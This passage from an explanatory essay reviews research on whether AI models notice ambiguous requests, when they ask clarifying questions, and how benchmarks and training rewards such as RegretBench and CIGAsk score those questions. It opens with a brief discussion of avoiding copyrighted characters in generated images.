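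Making original figures that don't look like Jones takes some care. In a study by He and colleagues, a language model rewrote prompts that named a character. Its rewrite of "Mario" still asked for a man with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls, which is probably why rewriting only cut the number of characters that appeared from about 30 in 50 to 14. Adding a *negative prompt*, a list of things that the picture should avoid, cut it to about four when the list included the character's name and associated keywords. The pictures still showed the general type, such as a cartoon mouse, which is what someone who asks for a cartoon mouse without naming Mickey needs. But the system has to recognise which character a description suggests before it can avoid that character.

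Another method aims for the most general picture that fits the request. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) attributes it to Chiba-Okabe and Su. This method might avoid the character, but it won't produce four interesting archaeologists.

To compare the replies, suppose as before that 60 of every 100 users want Jones and 40 want somebody else. A question costs 0.2 and a correction 0.4, where the right picture is worth 1. Suppose also that one in ten of the users who want somebody else wouldn't recognise Jones, that publishing him unknowingly costs 20, and that looking through a mixed set costs 0.03. These are the average losses:

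| Reply | Private use | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Jones only | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Somebody else only | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| A question | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two of each, without labels | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Two of each, with Jones labelled | 0.03 | 0.07 |

In the mixed sets, users who don't recognise Jones pick him half the time, and the label prevents nine in ten of those picks. The label makes the mixed set safe to publish from. It works the same way as writing "Paris, France" and is about as short.

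The table counts only losses to the user. The owner of the rights to Indiana Jones may object to any picture of him, labelled or not. A service without permission to draw him may have to rule out the mixed set. It could instead draw several original archaeologists and tell the user that none of them is Indiana Jones, so the 60 users who wanted him would be disappointed but would know why.

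## Whether models notice ambiguity, and whether their questions help

A model has to notice that the travel company owner's request could mean more than one thing before it can ask whether she wants Indiana Jones. It then has to decide to ask, and its question has to be useful. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and models often have one without the others.

### Noticing without asking

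*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, the collection that rewards systems for giving every plausible answer. AmbigQA labels 575 of them as ambiguous. The models answered the questions in one test and judged whether each was ambiguous in another.

Most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions, but they rarely acted on this when answering. Typically, more than 95% of a model's replies contained an answer. The Claude 3.5 models asked clarifying questions most often, but in at most about 5% of ambiguous cases.

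Su and Cardie conclude that models know a question is ambiguous but don't show it. "Know" seems generous, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and at least four did so for more than half of them. If a model flags 70% of the ambiguous questions and 55% of the clear ones, about 63% of the questions it flags will be ambiguous, compared with 57.5% of all the questions. GPT-4 had the opposite bias. It was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones.

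The set-up may also have discouraged questions, because Su and Cardie asked the models to answer directly. They sorted replies only into answers, refusals and clarifying questions. A reply that gave the populations of both Parises would count as an answer, and so would "Paris, France, has about two million inhabitants." The 95% figure therefore doesn't measure how often models picked one meaning without saying so. The models are also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 among the newest.

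When Su and Cardie gave models relevant Wikipedia passages, average accuracy rose from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones. But the models asked clarifying questions even less often and became more likely to judge a question clear. A passage about one candidate seems to make a question look answerable, even if the user meant a different one. This effect may matter more now that chatbots routinely search the web.

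### When the referent is missing altogether

Models ask for clarification much more often when a question is obviously missing information. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions in two forms. One form was complete, such as a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The other left out who or what the question was about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?"

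| Outcome | Complete question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

The models still answered two-thirds of the questions whose referent had been removed. About half of those answers were right, partly because some of the shortened questions still contained strong clues. Only 5.7% of the answers named the referent the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. The models also hedged their wrong answers about as often for incomplete questions (27%) as for complete ones (22%), a difference that could be due to chance.

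The two raters had at first marked most replies that only asked for the missing information as wrong answers, and a few as right ones. Sadi and colleagues found the mistake when they audited the labels, and reclassified 238 of the 239 replies to incomplete questions that make up the 33.7%. A test that scores replies only as right or wrong would have counted all of these requests for information against the model, so developers who train models to do well on such tests are teaching them to guess.

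Requests with a missing referent test something different from requests with a famous default. A question about "this chief" is visibly incomplete when nobody has mentioned a chief, and since no candidate is much more likely than the others, the model should ask who is meant. "What is the population of Paris?" looks complete, and a model that assumes the user means Paris, France is nearly always right. Never asking is therefore a fault when the referent is missing, but may be good judgement when there is a famous default.

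The gap is also easier to notice in the first case, so these models would probably think of Paris, Texas, less than a third of the time. *LHAW*, the project that removes information from long tasks, offers some support for this. When the researchers replaced a detail with vague words such as "the file", agents often made confident, incorrect assumptions. Deleting the detail completely seemed to make them more likely to notice the gap. A famous name should make the gap even harder to notice than "the file" does, because it doesn't sound vague.

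### Research agents that fill the gaps themselves

A wrong guess wastes more time when the model is about to spend an hour working from it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep-research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report. They tested GPT-5.4 with search tools and two smaller models trained for this kind of work, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch.

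To find out what people leave out of their queries, Wen and colleagues looked at how three junior researchers reworded their own after a disappointing report. Of 176 first attempts, 45% lacked a limit such as a period or place, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% didn't say what kind of answer the person wanted. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three existing test sets. The table shows how the agents responded when all of this information was missing, with the range across the three sets.

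| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The reports were much less faithful to the intent of the original query. On one set, Tongyi DeepResearch's score fell from 0.84 to 0.33. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the sources supported the text about as well as before. The user therefore gets a properly referenced report on the wrong subject, and the mistake is hard to spot.

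Two of the examples show an agent filling a gap with what it associates most strongly with the rest of the query. One query was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that controls bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. When the query no longer mentioned tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another query asked how sodium hydroxide improves zeolite, a mineral used to clean biogas. Wen and colleagues changed "sodium hydroxide" to "a base" and "zeolite" to "a mineral adsorbent". DR Tulu still defaulted to sodium hydroxide and zeolites, which was correct, and also discussed some alternatives. Its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

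In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that noticed nothing. This can't show that adding a note to the default makes a report worse, because the comparison is between different queries. Wen and colleagues suggest, probably correctly, that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is hard to fill. The score also ignores any correction that the note prompts the user to make.

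### A benchmark that charges for questions

How often a model asks says nothing about whether its questions are worth answering. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built a test called RegretBench to measure this. Each conversation starts with an ambiguous question, and a second model plays a user who has one of the possible meanings in mind. The tested model can ask up to five questions before it answers. Its reward is:

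reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model settles on the user's meaning and 0 if it doesn't. The length penalty depends on how much text the model writes. The model also loses reward for asking questions that don't help separate the candidates, asking questions after the meaning is already clear, or never committing to an answer. *Regret* is the difference between the model's reward and that of a reference strategy that is given the possible meanings and plans its questions around them.

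| Model | Found the user's meaning | Average number of questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| K2 Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 |

Asking for clarification clearly helps on these questions. K2-V2 almost never asked and found the right meaning only 39% of the time. One good question is usually enough, but Llama 4 Scout needed nearly twice as many questions as GPT-4.1 to reach the same accuracy. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest, achieved only about 44% of the reference strategy's gain over answering immediately.

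K2 Think's very poor score on RegretBench mostly reflects how much it wrote. Its penalty for length was 4.58, compared with 0.14 for Gemini. Length is an odd measure of the burden a question puts on users. "Which Paris?" receives almost no penalty because it is only two words long, but users still have to stop and reply.

Questions also help less when users are less cooperative. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.57 with a cooperative simulated user, 0.43 with one who gave vague replies, and 0.40 with one who sometimes contradicted themselves.

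RegretBench provides little evidence about how models handle famous candidates, partly by design, because Ta and colleagues removed questions in which one referent overwhelmingly dominates. They dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because it would be unnatural to ask which Neymar the user means, but kept "What did Bernoulli discover?" because several notable scientists share that surname. This is a sensible judgement about when to ask, but it means the benchmark can't identify a model that opens every conversation with a question, since the cases where doing so would be silly were removed.

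The less obvious but more important design choice is that RegretBench assigns the simulated user one of the possible meanings at random, with equal odds. Even among the names that survived the filter, some meanings are more famous than others. Suppose that of the people who ask about a certain surname, 70% mean one scientist, 20% a second and 10% a third. A model that assumes the first is right 70% of the time with real users but only 33% of the time in RegretBench. A perfect clarifying question is worth 0.30 with real users and 0.67 in the benchmark. If a question about the population of Paris had survived the filter, asking for clarification would have been worth 0.50 instead of 0.03.

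Giving each interpretation equal odds is reasonable for testing whether a model can resolve an ambiguity once it decides to try, but it is a poor basis for teaching the model when to try. Ta and colleagues suggest using their reward to train models, and a model trained this way would learn that fame is no evidence of what users mean.

### What counts as ambiguous

RegretBench treats a dominant referent as a reason to exclude a question, whereas AmbigQA counts a question as ambiguous no matter how unevenly people divide between its plausible readings.

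Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, come somewhere in between. Their method for finding which words make a question ambiguous begins with written instructions to a labelling model. Under these instructions, the model should lean towards marking a question as ambiguous if its answer has changed in the past 20 years or so, even if one answer is "more famous". "The flash" also counts as ambiguous, because it could mean the 1990 or the 2014 television series. But the instructions exempt questions with "a single universally dominant answer", such as who invented the theory of relativity.

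Under these rules, Lee and colleagues would probably count a question about the population of Paris as clear, and RegretBench would probably exclude it. AmbigQA would count it as ambiguous if the annotator thought of Paris, Texas. None of these definitions is wrong, but the choice changes what a low rate of asking means. Suppose that half of the 575 ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's sample have a dominant reading. A model that asked only when it was worth the trouble would then ask about 50% of them. Asking about all of them would be a nuisance, but asking about 5% still looks far too low.

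Lee and colleagues' method turns a labelling rule like this into a score, and it can record whether a candidate is dominant but not how dominant it is. For each ambiguous phrase, one model lists up to three interpretations, and another answers the question several times under each. The score depends on how much the answers vary between interpretations. If one reading is dominant, the first model is supposed to list only that one. If it lists more, the method gives them equal weight. For the population of Paris, the entropy would be 0 if the model lists only the one in France, or about 0.69 if it lists both cities. With odds of 97 to 3, it should be 0.13.

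Detecting ambiguity is also hard. On AmbigQA, the method using GPT-4 ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best older method that Lee and colleagues compared reached 61%. Some of the errors may be disagreements with the annotators about which questions count as ambiguous.

### Too many questions and too few

There is less room for argument when a task fails without the missing detail. *LHAW* gave five models a tool for asking a simulated user questions and counted how often each model used it. The first three columns of figures show the share of attempts in which the model asked a question. For the last two, another model read the attempts that contained questions and judged whether the tested model had asked too much or too little.

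| Model | Using software tools | Office work | Fixing code | Asked too much | Asked too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 8% | 31% |

In earlier trials, agents had reliably worked out the missing detail themselves in 20 of the 100 software-tool tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts overall, so it must have asked in at least 85% of its attempts at those 20 tasks, where it probably didn't need to.

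GPT-5.2's frequent questions raised its completion rate on the software-tool tasks from 42% to 74%, counting a task as complete if any of three attempts succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash, which asked about half as often, went from 44% to 65%. But GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question as the other four models. Whether its nine-point lead over Gemini 3 Flash is worth the extra questions depends on how much the user minds being asked, which *LHAW* doesn't quantify.

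The researchers tested whether a model takes the user's time into account. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer, or that she was very busy and it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Across 300 attempts, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy one 124. The waiting user's answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 points and the busy user's by 16.7. With the busy user, the model behaved as if c, the burden of a question, were higher, as the rule for when to ask recommends. A product could quite easily tell a model how busy its user is.

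Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that beyond a certain point, extra questions often didn't help an agent fix software bugs, or made it worse at fixing them. They had removed important information from the bug reports, which cut the share of bugs the agent could fix from 43.8% to 23.7%. Many of the extra questions were about things that a person reporting a bug wouldn't know, such as the internal state of a cache. They then trained a small model to ask only for information that was likely to matter and that users could supply. Agents fixed about as many bugs with its help as with GPT-5's, and it asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

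The same goes for people with common names, since a user may know a John Smith's job but not his birth date. When Ta and colleagues wrote instructions to improve models' questions, they advised asking about something concrete, such as an occupation or a city, instead of asking "Which person do you mean?"

### Searching before asking

A web search can turn up candidates a model wouldn't have thought of. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make use of this. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 research tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguities planted along the way. They usually created an ambiguity by replacing a detail that fit only one candidate with one that fit several, such as the same author. An agent that asks about the ambiguity gets a clue from a simulated user.

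Agents that searched and then asked got past 93.4% of the ambiguous steps, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed more or less immediately and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed.

The first figure is high partly because Tao and colleagues chose clues that would resolve the ambiguity. The gap between the last two may be partly due to agents searching longest on the hardest steps. Still, the extra searching clearly wasn't enough. Tao and colleagues think these agents had often seen several candidates but didn't ask which one was meant. This fits Su and Cardie's finding that supporting text makes models ask less. Searching helps with an ambiguous name only if the model stops to check when the results include a second candidate.

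Models that rarely ask questions can still ask useful ones. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 89.5% of its questions got it past the step where it was stuck. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, and 60.7% of its questions did.

Reminding the agents that a task might be ambiguous raised their average detection score from 45% to 65%. This score combines how many ambiguities they caught with how often they were right to ask. The share of tasks they completed correctly rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell slightly. In a task with three ambiguities, catching one more doesn't help if the agent still misses another.

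The agents noticed false statements in a task more easily than descriptions that fitted several things. A false statement conflicts with the search results. But if a user asks "What is the population of Paris?" and means Paris, Texas, a model could read 50 pages about the French capital without finding anything that conflicts with the question.

### Training a model to ask

If reminders have only a limited effect, developers can try rewarding good questions during training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a method called CIGAsk, which gives separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking something useful. In the paper's example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table she is asking about has figures for both 2018 and 2019.

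1. A small model, Qwen2.5, first learns the format from sample conversations that include clarifying questions.
2. It then makes five attempts at each query and can ask up to three questions in each. GPT-4o plays the user and knows which year she means.
3. Each attempt earns a reward for how closely its final answer matches the correct one.
4. Each question earns a reward for how much the user's reply helped. A fixed reference model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it, and the reward is 0.3 times the logarithm of the ratio, within limits. If the reply "2019" raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the question earns 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21. A reply that changes nothing earns 0.
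5. Each attempt also earns a bonus based on whether annotators labelled the query ambiguous. Asking about an ambiguous query earns 0.3. Failing to ask about one loses 0.3, and so does asking about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly earns 0.
6. Training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the better attempts.

The reference model in step 4 never changes. If the model in training scored its own questions, a question's score would shift as the model learned, and the model might start rewarding itself for questions that help nobody.

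The table shows the method's results on PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial documents. Accuracy is word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method (Qwen2.5-7B) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Told to ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Free to choose | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Sample conversations only | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
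| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

The third row shows the failure that CIGAsk corrects. When the model could choose whether to ask, it did worse than chance, asking more often about clear queries than about ambiguous ones. After learning from sample conversations, it gave better answers but stopped asking altogether. When Li and colleagues removed the bonus in step 5, the trained model asked about far fewer of the ambiguous queries. When they removed the reward in step 4, it gave worse answers after asking.

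CIGAsk still asks too many questions. Only about 16% of the queries in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so for every 100 queries, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. About three in five of its questions would be unnecessary.

The bonus may be part of the reason. If the model assigns probability *a* to annotators having labelled a query ambiguous, asking earns 0.3*a* − 0.3(1 − *a*) on average, and answering earns −0.3*a*. Asking is therefore better whenever *a* is above one-third. If answering a clear query also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one-half. The training procedure rescales rewards within each set of five attempts, which weakens this effect, but the bonus still seems to favour asking.

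It also relies on a yes-or-no label. An annotator who thinks of Texas will label the population of Paris ambiguous, and the model will then earn the full 0.3 for an unnecessary question. An annotator who doesn't think of Texas will teach the model not to ask. A better bonus would depend on how useful the question was, but the training data would then have to record roughly how many people mean each candidate and what happens to them if the model guesses wrong.
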